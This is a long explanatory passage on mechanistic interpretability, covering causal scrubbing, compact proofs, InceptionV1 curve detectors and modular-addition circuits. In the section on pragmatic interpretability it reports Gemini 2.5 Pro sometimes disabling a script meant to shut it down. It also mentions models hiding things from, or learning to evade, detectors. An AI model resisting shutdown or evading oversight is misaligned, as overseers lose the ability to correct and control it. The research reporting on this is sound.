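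Bushnaq applied this measure to sparse autoencoders. The best result Bushnaq knew of came from OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4, which kept about a tenth of the original compute. Most others probably kept between a hundredth and a tenth, even with a dictionary in only one layer. People who replied largely agreed, though one noted that the right scaling curve for a given model is hard to find and that a dictionary may be useful despite a large loss.

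The objection is right about the scale, and it applies to any explanation of a language model whose only reported measure is loss recovered. But a small remaining loss isn't enough. Bushnaq adds that the network's own neurons reconstruct its activations perfectly, and we learn nothing from that reconstruction.

### The bracket checker

Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on a network that its researchers thought they already understood, a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer. It decided whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets was balanced, and it was right 99.99% of the time on random sequences.

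A sequence is balanced if it has as many opening as closing brackets and if no bracket opens without closing later. The researchers had found what looked like an algorithm that tests exactly these two conditions. At each position, a head in the first layer averages over the brackets from there to the end, giving the share that are opening brackets. In a balanced sequence, that share is one half for the whole sequence and never more than one half for any ending. The MLP layers turn the shares into yes-or-no values. Two later heads then indicate whether the share for the whole sequence is one half, and a third indicates whether the share for any ending exceeds one half.

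The researchers' first formal hypothesis covered only the last step, the outputs of the three heads, and it recovered 88% of the loss. The plots showed that it fell short partly because the first two heads also signalled "unbalanced" for sequences such as ")(", which have equal numbers of both brackets but start with a closing one. Adding a check on the first bracket raised the score to 93%, but the score fell again when the researchers specified where the heads get their information.

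| What the hypothesis specifies | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (shuffled outputs) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| Two heads report equal numbers, a third reports the endings | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The two heads also check the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, and how the two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same, and how the third head gets its information instead | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
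| Both accounts together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| The original network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |

The score was 72%, but the scrubbed network's loss of 1.22 was more than twice that of a program that ignores the brackets. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, and a program that always gave that probability would have a loss of 0.57. The scrubbed network was more accurate than this program, at 82% against 74%, but its loss was higher because it remained very confident when it was wrong.

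The scores fell short partly because the test is strict. The third head responds to a problem at any position, and the procedure drew a separate input for each of up to 40 positions, so one unlucky draw could make the answer wrong. The rest of the shortfall comes from real gaps in the explanation. The first-layer head gives some weight to earlier brackets, whereas the explanation assumed it averages only over later ones. Correcting for this raised one score from 77% to 84%. There were also signs that a head missing from the explanation detects some unbalanced sequences and passes the information on.

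As the original explanation said, the network does seem to compute these shares and compare them with one half. But that explanation had sounded complete, and the experiments that first supported it had not revealed how much was missing. The first score, 88%, also didn't show that the missing piece was a check on the first bracket. A few months later, one of the researchers wrote that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret such numbers.

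### Stricter tests

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the output unchanged. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed separately, also tests swaps that should change it. Suppose that a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes S, the sum of the first two. Researchers run the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then copy the activation that supposedly holds S from the second run into the first. The network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12, instead of 6 or 15, the correct answers for the two inputs. It is unlikely to produce that specific wrong answer by accident. However, a swap may create a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use, so a correct hypothesis could fail the test. Geiger regards steering as a separate matter, and in *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up* describes prediction and control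 as not really the core idea of mechanistic interpretability.

The swapping tests all leave the learned weights in place. A researcher who claims to know how those weights compute a feature can go further by replacing them with weights written from the explanation alone and measuring how well the network works. For the edge detector, this means replacing 1.04 and −0.93 with 1 and −1. If the network still works well, the explanation is sufficient to build the feature. Training may still have found a different method, because different algorithms can compute the same function, so the researcher must also compare the new weights with the old.

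Any test on a sample can miss a rare failure. Running every input would find it, but this is rarely possible and would explain nothing. A compact proof uses an explanation to get a guarantee with less computation. If the edge detector's two pixels each have 256 levels of brightness, there are 65,536 possible inputs. The weights differ from 1 and −1 by 0.04 and 0.07, so for brightnesses between 0 and 1, the output differs from the exact difference in brightness by at most 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.11. Calculating this bound takes two subtractions and a sum instead of 65,536 runs, but it is possible only because someone noticed that the detector computes a difference.

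For a whole network, researchers write a program called a verifier, which takes the weights and the explanation and returns a lower bound on accuracy that holds even in the worst case (*Evaluating Explanations*, 2025). A poor explanation leads to a bound too low to be useful, or to a proof nearly as long as checking every input. Gross and colleagues (2024) introduced the approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. They found that the tightness of the bound can be used to measure how faithful the explanation is. Small errors without any pattern are the main obstacle, because a worst-case proof must assume they all add up.

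Surprise accounting, a proposal from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, doesn't require an explanation to hold in the worst case, but still requires it to be short. It adds the bits needed to state an explanation to the bits of surprise that remain after accepting it. Suppose, to simplify, that a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without an explanation, each correct answer is as surprising as the result of a coin toss, which is 1 bit, so the total is 1,000 bits. An explanation that takes 150 bits to state and predicts each answer with 90% confidence leaves 1,000 × log₂(1/0.9) = 152 bits of surprise, for a total of 302. A lookup table leaves no surprise but takes 1,000 bits to state, so it is no better than having no explanation. Of these tests, only surprise accounting measures an explanation's length and its errors in the same unit.

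### Is completeness worth seeking?

Fewer explanations pass stricter tests, and two essays published in December 2025 drew opposite conclusions from this. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had given up the goal of complete reverse engineering. In a summary published with the essay, they said they were disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including their own, and described methods that struggle with large models, long chains of reasoning and autonomous agents.

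Their first premise is that a network has some legible structure that explains the main features of its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the legible structure but made little progress on the rules of thumb. Their second premise is that researchers easily fool themselves when they have no concrete task to measure progress against. Their team spent much of 2024 lowering the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders without knowing what error would be low enough, and learned more once it tried to use the autoencoders for something.

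So they now choose a practical problem and try the simplest methods first. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, they read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. Once the prompt stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* makes the same point about Sonnet 4.5, where a simple subtraction worked after years of work aimed at near-complete understanding had not helped.

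Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, replied that the ambitious programme was not dead. Different causes can produce the same behaviour, especially if a model is deliberately hiding something, and researchers who know the mechanism can tell them apart. Gao compares this to using a debugger instead of adding print statements throughout a program. A method that works for unknown reasons may also stop working without warning when models change.

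Gao accepts that "full understanding" has no watertight definition, and that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests anyone can devise. Gao sees this as an advantage because it leaves plenty of room to measure improvement. The GPT-2 circuit from 2022 had over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. OpenAI's sparse models perform tasks of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, as in the circuit that closes Python strings. OpenAI trained these models to be simple, so the comparison is weaker evidence about ordinary models. Gao's next target is a fully interpretable model the size of GPT-1, from 2018.

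One critic replied to Gao that no person could keep all the details of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* also doubts that anyone can describe a terabyte of weights briefly enough for people to grasp. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote in a review of the method that no one had ever produced a very faithful explanation outside toy models and that Redwood should not have tried.

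Defenders of the ambitious programme answer that the alternative can achieve only so much. They argue that a model trained against a simple detector may learn to evade it, whereas someone who understands the cause of a problem can fix it. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* adds that only ambitious work could guarantee, for example, that a model is reporting its beliefs honestly. Nanda and colleagues do not rule this out and want some researchers to continue the ambitious work, but they dispute how many should.

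Their evidence on usefulness is convincing, because the examples show that one can fix a model without understanding it, and no complete explanation has yet done as much for a commercial model. Their evidence on whether complete explanations are possible is weaker, because the argument from detail concerns whole models. A single feature may depend on only a few inputs and weights, in which case one can explain briefly when it is active and how the weights compute it, whatever the rest of the network contains. The argument has more force against explaining how later layers use the feature, since any of them can read it, and a complete explanation has to find every layer that does or put a limit on what the others contribute.

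## Curve detectors in an image network

Ten neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 are among the most thoroughly explained features in any network of practical size. They are in its fifth layer, mixed3b, and each is active where an image contains a curve at a particular angle, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Researchers at OpenAI chose them because they are only slightly more complicated than edge detectors, which hardly anyone doubts exist, and because a program can draw any number of test curves. The neurons are also close enough to the input that one can trace every connection back to it. The researchers expected the work to take a week, but it took months.

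### When the neurons are active

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for calling these neurons curve detectors, four of which depend only on what activates the neurons. One of these four is feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. Everything in the resulting picture is there because it raised the activation, so the method tests for cause and not only for correlation. For these neurons the result was always a curve, even when the researchers also rewarded variety among the pictures. If a neuron had responded equally to curves and cats, some of the pictures would have shown cats. The pictures also had contrasting colours on the two sides of the curve, and short lines at right angles to it. The researchers suggested several possible explanations for these lines, such as the spokes of wheels and the markings on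 clocks, but did not favour any of them.

Looking only at the strongest activations can be misleading, so the researchers also examined neuron 379 over its whole range of activations. Its value before ReLU averaged about −200, and it was active in 11% of cases. Well-formed curves at the right angle produced the strongest activations, and curves that were too flat or slightly turned produced weak ones. Straight lines mostly gave values near zero before ReLU, while curves turned by more than 45 degrees gave the most negative values.

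The neuron was responding to curves in the photographs that activated it most, though many of them showed clocks. The researchers checked this by multiplying each input from the previous layer by its weight and generating a picture of the inputs that had contributed most.

One of the researchers also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong angle and unrelated images. The labels matched the strong activations well, but strong activations are very rare, so the group weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs. With this weighting, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation.

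The group attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, because pictures of the contributing inputs showed faint curves that the labeller had missed. That is plausible, but the pictures are not independent evidence, because a neuron that gets most of its input from line and curve detectors will tend to produce curved pictures whatever is in the photograph.

Drawn curves gave the researchers more control, because they could vary the angle and the curvature. Some simple drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Tighter curves activated the neuron over a wider range of angles, as expected, because a tight curve contains more directions than a flat one. Colour and brightness made little difference. Straight edges at the right angle produced a partial response, and so did corners when one side lined up with the curve that activates the neuron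 most. The response grew as the researchers rounded the corners off.

In the same drawings, changes in angle or curvature that a person can barely see sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. The description "more active for better curves" is therefore right on average, but it can't predict the exact activation on a given image.

Finally, the researchers rotated photographs and plotted each neuron's activation against the angle, which gives a tuning curve. Each tuning curve had a single bump around the neuron's preferred angle, and as one neuron's activation fell, its neighbour's rose. The ten bumps covered most of the circle but left two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other neurons in the layer, which respond to curves at two different angles, seemed to help fill these gaps.

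### How the weights compute a curve

The computation takes five layers. Most neurons in the first layer respond either to colour contrast or to an edge at one angle. The edge detectors are called Gabor filters. Some neurons in the second layer add up the outputs of Gabor filters that differ only in which side of the edge is dark, much as the two-pixel circuit did for its two kinds of edge. The third layer combines the results to detect short lines and tiny curves. The fourth layer contains detectors for longer lines and early curve detectors, and neurons in the fifth layer, mixed3b, combine their outputs.

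For the last step, the value of a curve detector at position p, before ReLU, is roughly

z(p) = b + Σ_c Σ_d W_c(d) a_c(p + d),

where c runs over the channels of the fourth layer, a_c is a channel's activation, b is the bias, and d runs over the 25 positions of a 5 by 5 window. Olah and colleagues looked at the 25 weights from an early curve detector to a later one that prefers the same angle. The positive weights form an arc with the shape of the curve itself, and the weights around it are negative or near zero. At each point along the arc, the later neuron thus receives a positive contribution if the early detector has found a small piece of curve running in the right direction. An early detector for the opposite angle has negative weights along the same arc.

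Suppose, to simplify, that the arc covers five positions and the bias is −2. At each position, the weight is 1 for the matching early detector and −1 for the opposing one. If the matching detector is active at strength 1 all along the arc, the result is 5 − 2 = 3. A fragment covering two positions gives 2 − 2 = 0. A curve that bends the other way and touches the arc at one position gives −1 − 2 = −3, which ReLU turns into zero. The negative weights may also explain why the curve detectors in mixed3b don't respond to curves facing the opposite way, while the early ones respond weakly.

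The formula is only approximate because it leaves out a ReLU. Between the two layers, InceptionV1 compresses the channels into a smaller number, applies ReLU, and then applies the 5 by 5 weights. The researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together as if there were no ReLU between them, which makes the weights readable but overlooks cases where the compressed value is negative and ReLU outputs zero. Their pictures of contributing inputs use the same simplification. They also found many smaller weights whose role they did not understand, though they saw no sign in these of a second, unrelated cause of activation.

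*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces the same construction in a transformer that processes images, a very different design from InceptionV1. Line detectors combine into a simple curve detector, which combines with further line detectors to produce a detector for the upper half of a curve. This supports the idea that building curves from lines is a natural solution rather than an accident of how InceptionV1 applies its weights.

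### Rotated copies

If each of the ten neurons had a mechanism of its own, the explanation would be ten times as long. But they are approximately rotated copies of one another. Turning the image by the angle between two neighbouring detectors moves the activation from one to the next, just as if someone had left the image alone and relabelled the neurons. Mathematicians call this property equivariance and write it as

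f(g·x) = g·f(x),

where x is the image, f gives the list of activations, and g rotates the image on the left side and shifts the list on the right.

The weights have the same symmetry. Let W(α, β, d) be the weight at offset d from an early detector for angle α to a later one for angle β. If R_γ turns an offset through the angle γ, then

W(α + γ, β + γ, R_γ d) ≈ W(α, β, d).

Apart from the rotation, the weights between two detectors depend only on the difference between their angles. With ten evenly spaced detectors in each layer, there would be 100 pairs and 2,500 weights to explain. The symmetry reduces these to ten patterns of 25 weights, one for each difference in angle. Over the whole curve circuit, it reduces the amount a person has to understand by a factor of about 50.

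Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, compare these rotated copies to a function that is repeated throughout a program but needs to be understood only once. They illustrate this with four curve detectors 90 degrees apart, chosen because their weights are unusually clean. The other copies are less exact. Some families have a missing member, and a single neuron may be wired slightly differently from the rest. A square grid of weights also can't be rotated exactly by 36 degrees, only by multiples of 90. Treating the copies as identical therefore shortens the explanation but adds further error.

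The group also predicted that if the families in InceptionV1 were rotated copies of single features, the same families should appear in a network designed to produce such copies. To test this, they trained a new image classifier whose design forced half of the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to ignore rotation. Nobody had tuned the network, so it classified images very badly, but it learned curve detectors and other families the group had described, such as detectors for object boundaries and fur direction.

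Researchers originally found such families by looking through neurons one at a time. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) automated the search by training a dictionary on how mixed3b responds to rotated and mirrored versions of the same images. The entries fell into families that matched the types researchers had already proposed. The method also distinguished the symmetry of lines, which look the same after half a turn, from that of curves, which need a full turn.

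### A network written by hand

The most demanding test of the mechanism was to build it. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a network whose weights one of the researchers set from the explanation, without training and without looking at the original weights. As Olah (2020) explains in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending with the curve detectors. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, too many to set one by one, so the program had to rely on general rules such as the arc and its rotations.

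Cammarata and colleagues tested the artificial and natural neurons on the same drawn curves and found that they responded similarly across a range of angles and radii. The explanation is therefore enough to build a detector for drawn curves.

But the artificial detectors handle changes in colour and texture less well than the natural ones. The difference is apparent in photographs, which contain many such changes, but not in drawings. In InceptionV1, neurons that handle colour and texture feed into the shape detectors at several stages, and the handwritten version has no equivalent that works as well. The handwritten version therefore shows that the researchers understood how the network computes shape, which is only part of what makes a detector useful on real images.

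### High-low frequency detectors

Curve detectors were easy to guess because neuroscientists had already found curve-detecting cells in animals. A sceptic could therefore say that the researchers succeeded only because they knew what to look for. High-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, are a better test of the method because nobody had expected them.

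InceptionV1 has fifteen high-low frequency detectors in its fourth layer, mixed3a. The evidence for what they detect is much the same as for curve detectors, and includes tests with drawn patterns that vary in angle and in the difference in detail between the two sides. They also respond to text in a watermark and to the brushed metal beside a music player's shiny screen, so they are not simply boundary detectors.

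The weights show how the network builds them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* used matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights with a few repeated patterns, and found two groups of neurons in the layer below. One group responds to fine detail at any angle and the other to smooth areas. If H and L are the combined activations of these groups, the value of a detector before ReLU is approximately

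z(p) = b + Σ_d s(d) [H(p + d) − L(p + d)],

where s(d) is positive on one side of the window and negative on the other. Rotating the pattern s gives the other members of the family. This is an even shorter account than the one for curves, since the two inputs do not rotate at all. Drawn textures confirmed that H rises with the amount of fine detail and L falls, largely regardless of angle.

Some details do not fit the explanation. One input neuron that detects contrasts in texture has a direction, yet its weights resemble those of the neurons that detect fine detail. The fine-detail group also responds slightly to bright green and magenta.

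The detectors' main use is in the next layer. Of the 20 neurons there with the strongest connections to the family, eight help to detect boundaries, mostly regardless of which side has the detail. A boundary detector for vertical edges, for example, has positive weights from detectors facing either way. Negative weights instead indicate that a surface should continue without a break. In the other image networks the researchers compared, the family also lies between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. Wherever the researchers repeated the factorisation, they found two similar groups of inputs.

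By 2020 the OpenAI group believed it understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the first five layers. The group held the curve detectors to a higher standard. Olah said in a talk that no human being understood any non-trivial neural network.

### The missing curve detectors

The gaps between the ten tuning curves suggested that the family was incomplete. In 2024 Gorton, in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers. Some entries in the dictionary for mixed3b closely matched the known neurons. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to curves at angles for which no neuron existed. The network represented these curves with combinations of neurons rather than single ones.

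Gorton also looked at neuron 359, which responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into three entries, one for each curve and one for both. When Gorton raised the penalty on active entries, the entry for both curves weakened and the other two strengthened, which suggests that the combined entry was a flaw in the dictionary. Gorton calls the work a very early report and bases it on selected examples, so it does not establish how many curve detectors the layer has, but it does refute the earlier claim that the neurons cover every angle by themselves.

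Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, go further and question whether there is a number to find. Cammarata is one of the authors. Their method groups directions into blocks and lets an activation take any position within a block, so that a feature can be a continuous surface or loop. In InceptionV1 they found one continuous family of states for curves, from which all the known curve neurons take their readings. It includes further Fourier modes, which are waves of the form

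cos(kθ) and sin(kθ),

where θ is the angle of the curve and k counts the repetitions in a full turn. A weighted sum that used only k = 1 would rise and fall as gradually as a single cosine. Higher values of k allow the narrower peaks that a curve detector needs.

On this view, the ten neurons sample a continuous representation of curves, much as ten thermometers sample the temperature across a room. One can still explain each neuron's response from the weights, and the older account of each neuron still holds. But the list of ten no longer describes everything that mixed3b represents about curves, and a later neuron may use the parts that fall between them.

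### How complete the explanation is

The explanation of when a curve detector activates works well for clear curves but poorly for faint ones, which account for much of the neuron's activity. The explanation of the weights is stronger, because the network with handwritten weights depends on it, but it omits the ReLU in the compression step, the many small weights, and much of the circuitry for colour and texture.

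The curve detectors' largest connections to later neurons make sense. Curve detectors arranged around a centre and facing inwards produce a circle detector, and the same detectors facing outwards produce a neuron for curves that bend away from the centre. Others contribute to spirals and three-dimensional shapes. It is easier to find every use of the curve detectors in InceptionV1 than it would be in a transformer, because InceptionV1 has no residual stream and their output must pass through the next layer. In principle, one could list all their connections there, though many are small and nobody has explained what each one does.

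The range of inputs is reasonably clear, since the researchers used drawings with known angles and radii and photographs from ImageNet, the collection on which InceptionV1 was trained. The error is the weakest part, because neither measurement shows how much of InceptionV1's performance the explanation preserves. The 55% figure measures agreement with one person's labels, and the comparison with the handwritten network covers drawn curves. One could measure the preserved performance by replacing the original detectors with the handwritten ones and counting how many more photographs the network misclassifies. That would also measure the combined effect of the small weights, which might be large even if no single weight matters much.

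## Modular addition and group multiplication

Small networks trained to add modulo a prime number p contain some of the best-explained features in the field. To add modulo 7, one adds as usual and keeps the remainder after dividing by 7, so 5 + 4 gives 2. The task has only p² possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. For curve detectors, researchers can only estimate how far the explanation is off, because nobody can list every photograph that contains a curve. The first account of modular addition, from 2023, left part of the middle of the computation unexplained, and researchers were still revising it three years later.

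### Addition by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113, given inputs of the form "a b =". The network had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest. It first memorised the training pairs and did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay that researchers call grokking.

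Memorised answers are no help with new pairs, so the network must have learned a method. Nanda and colleagues found that it places the numbers on a circle and adds by rotating. Let k be a whole number, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The method has three steps:

1. The embedding, which is the table of vectors for the input tokens, replaces a with cos(wa) and sin(wa). These are the coordinates of a point on a circle at the angle wa. It does the same for b.
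2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points into the point for the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
3. The output weights give every possible answer c the score
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the third step is only a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network never has to compute a remainder, because a sum that goes past p starts another turn of the circle.

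For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, each number is 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees further round the circle than the last, so 5 is at 257 degrees and 4 is at 206. These angles add up to 463 degrees, a full turn plus 103 degrees, which is the position of 2. The scores are as follows.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
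| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 1 and 2 added | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| k = 1, 2 and 3 added | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the right answer, 2, scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. The second frequency arranges the numbers in a different order around the circle, so 2 has different neighbours and its lead grows to 1.60. With all three frequencies, every wrong answer gets the same low score.

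A single frequency is much less practical when the modulus is larger. Modulo 113, the right answer would score 1 and the runner-up 0.998, so a little noise could reverse their order. The trained network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we weight them equally, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than 2.59.

### Evidence and leftovers

The embedding consists almost entirely of waves at six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers use five of them. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce the weights from the neurons to the scores with a remainder of less than 0.55%.

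If the account is right, the neurons' activations along those ten directions should equal cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), up to a constant factor. Nanda and colleagues found that these functions explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores, one for each possible answer to each pair of inputs. Most neurons use a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula with waves of only one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. When the researchers replaced those neurons' activations with the formula's values, the loss rose by 3%.

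Ablations supported the same conclusion. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores clearly raised the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

This leaves 79 neurons that fit the formula less well, a sixth frequency in the embedding with no apparent use, and a twentieth of the variance in the scores. The network does better without most of this, so it is probably left over from training rather than a hidden part of the method. The loss was only 0.00000024, so even large percentage changes in it correspond to little change in the answers.

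The explanation also helped researchers understand grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would perform at each stage of training if it used only the five frequencies. They found that the method developed gradually and was largely in place before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came when weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, removed the memorised answers.

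The main gap in the explanation was the second step. The identities require multiplying cos(wa) by cos(wb), but a ReLU neuron can only add up its inputs and cut off negative results. The study showed what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but not how the neurons compute the output from the input.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the clock algorithm and asked whether other networks learn it too. They trained one transformer with ordinary attention, which gives a network a way to multiply, and another with attention fixed to treat the two numbers alike. The second network lacked that way to multiply and appeared to have learned a different method, which they called the pizza algorithm.

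This method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and its first coordinate is

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2),

with a matching formula for the sine. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network therefore only has to find out which line the midpoint is closest to, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in. That takes absolute values rather than multiplication, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score for answer c is then approximately

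|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor shrinks that score when a and b are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. Modulo 7 and with k = 1, it reduces the scores for 5 + 4 to 90% of their size and those for 5 + 1 to 22%. With k = 2, the scores for 5 + 1 are reduced only to 90%. This is another reason a pizza network needs several frequencies, since each covers pairs on which another is weak.

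Zhong and colleagues tested both formulas on the network with fixed attention, using one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. A single circle was enough for 33% of the sums, and three circles were enough for 91%. As the researchers mixed in more ordinary attention, the trained networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock, though some seemed to combine the two.

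They also found that, by a strict measure, only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. The others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left unexplained. This was discouraging for anyone who hoped to explain one network and apply the result to the next, because if a task this simple had several methods, a harder one might have a great many.

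### How the neurons do it

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled the gap in the MLP layer for pizza networks. Each neuron has a phase φ, the amount by which its wave is shifted. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, its activation is ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)]. Its output weight for the answer c is cos(wc + 2φ), with exactly twice the phase. If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread phases, their total contribution would be the integral

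∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

taken over a full turn. The right side is the score that the network needs.

A real network has a limited number of neurons, so its sum only approximates the integral. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, as when students estimate the area under a curve by adding up narrow rectangles. The width of the rectangles limits the error, and Yip and colleagues used this to bound the MLP layer's error on all inputs from the weights, without running the network on each input. They found the same structure in another 150 transformers. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that even if the phases are random rather than evenly spread, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

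The same idea brings the clock and the pizza closer together. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, fitted waves to the neurons of both kinds of transformer and of plain networks without attention, with one to four layers. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's value before ReLU was close to

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂).

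This is a sum of two waves. Nanda and colleagues had described the neurons with formulas that contain products, but at this stage even the supposed clock networks only add the waves.

McCracken and colleagues compare the method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that the remainders of a number below 91 after division by 7 and by 13 determine the number. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. A prime such as 113 can't be split up like this, but a network can do something similar with overlapping groups. In the table for 5 + 4, the first frequency gives positive scores to the answers 1, 2 and 3, and the second to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 is in both groups. The researchers proved that the number of random frequencies needed for the correct answer to score well above the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number that trained networks used grew in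 the same way.

This description applies to more networks than the earlier ones because it is less specific. It covers which answers each frequency favours but not how the weights achieve that, so it has to be combined with something like the integral to explain a particular feature. McCracken and colleagues also could not say how many neurons each frequency requires, or why networks with a trained embedding use a few frequencies while simpler ones use all of them.

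In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock algorithm, as originally described, does not occur naturally. Before the MLP layer, a clock network should place every pair of numbers on the edge of a circle, while a pizza network should fill the disc with midpoints. They downloaded the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and found that its pairs filled a disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with ordinary attention and those with fixed attention were almost indistinguishable by this measure.

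The follow-up settles what enters the neurons, but Zhong and colleagues had based their distinction mostly on the final scores, which depended strongly on a − b in one network and much less in the other. Yip and colleagues found that their pizza networks also used waves at twice each main frequency, which compensated for the weak pairs and made the final scores look more like a clock's. So the two algorithms are probably better seen as variations on one method than as competing ones.

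He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give the most exact account so far, for a network with one layer of neurons and no attention. Suppose that every frequency has equally many neurons, that their phases are balanced, and that the neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. The score for c is then proportional to

−1 + (p/2)[c = a + b] + (p/4)([c = 2a] + [c = 2b]),

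where each square bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 if it doesn't. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer 2 gets 2.5. The answers 3 and 1, which are twice 5 and twice 4, get 0.75, and all others get −1. The false peaks are a trace of the pizza's weakness, and they stay below the true one for any pair.

Replacing ReLU with squaring is a simplification, but an experiment supports it. He et al. trained a network with ReLU, then swapped in other functions without retraining. With x², x⁴ or |x|, the network still answered every question correctly. With x or x³, it was right about 4% of the time, which is the chance rate for p = 23. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and when the phases are balanced, the contributions from x/2 cancel out. This leaves |x|/2, which, like x², has the same value for x and −x.

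They also explain why each neuron ends up with one frequency. At the start of training, a neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. A frequency grows faster than the others, and eventually dominates, if its initial wave is large and its output phase is near twice its input phase. Which frequency dominates depends on the random starting values, so two networks can use the same method with different frequencies.

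### Rearranging five cards

Addition modulo p is an example of a group, a collection of things with a rule for combining any two, where every step can be undone. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards form another group, S₅. Doing one rearrangement and then another gives a third, and unlike in addition, the order matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn any group by a generalised version of the clock. They used a branch of mathematics called representation theory, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. According to their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each answer c the score

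trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹),

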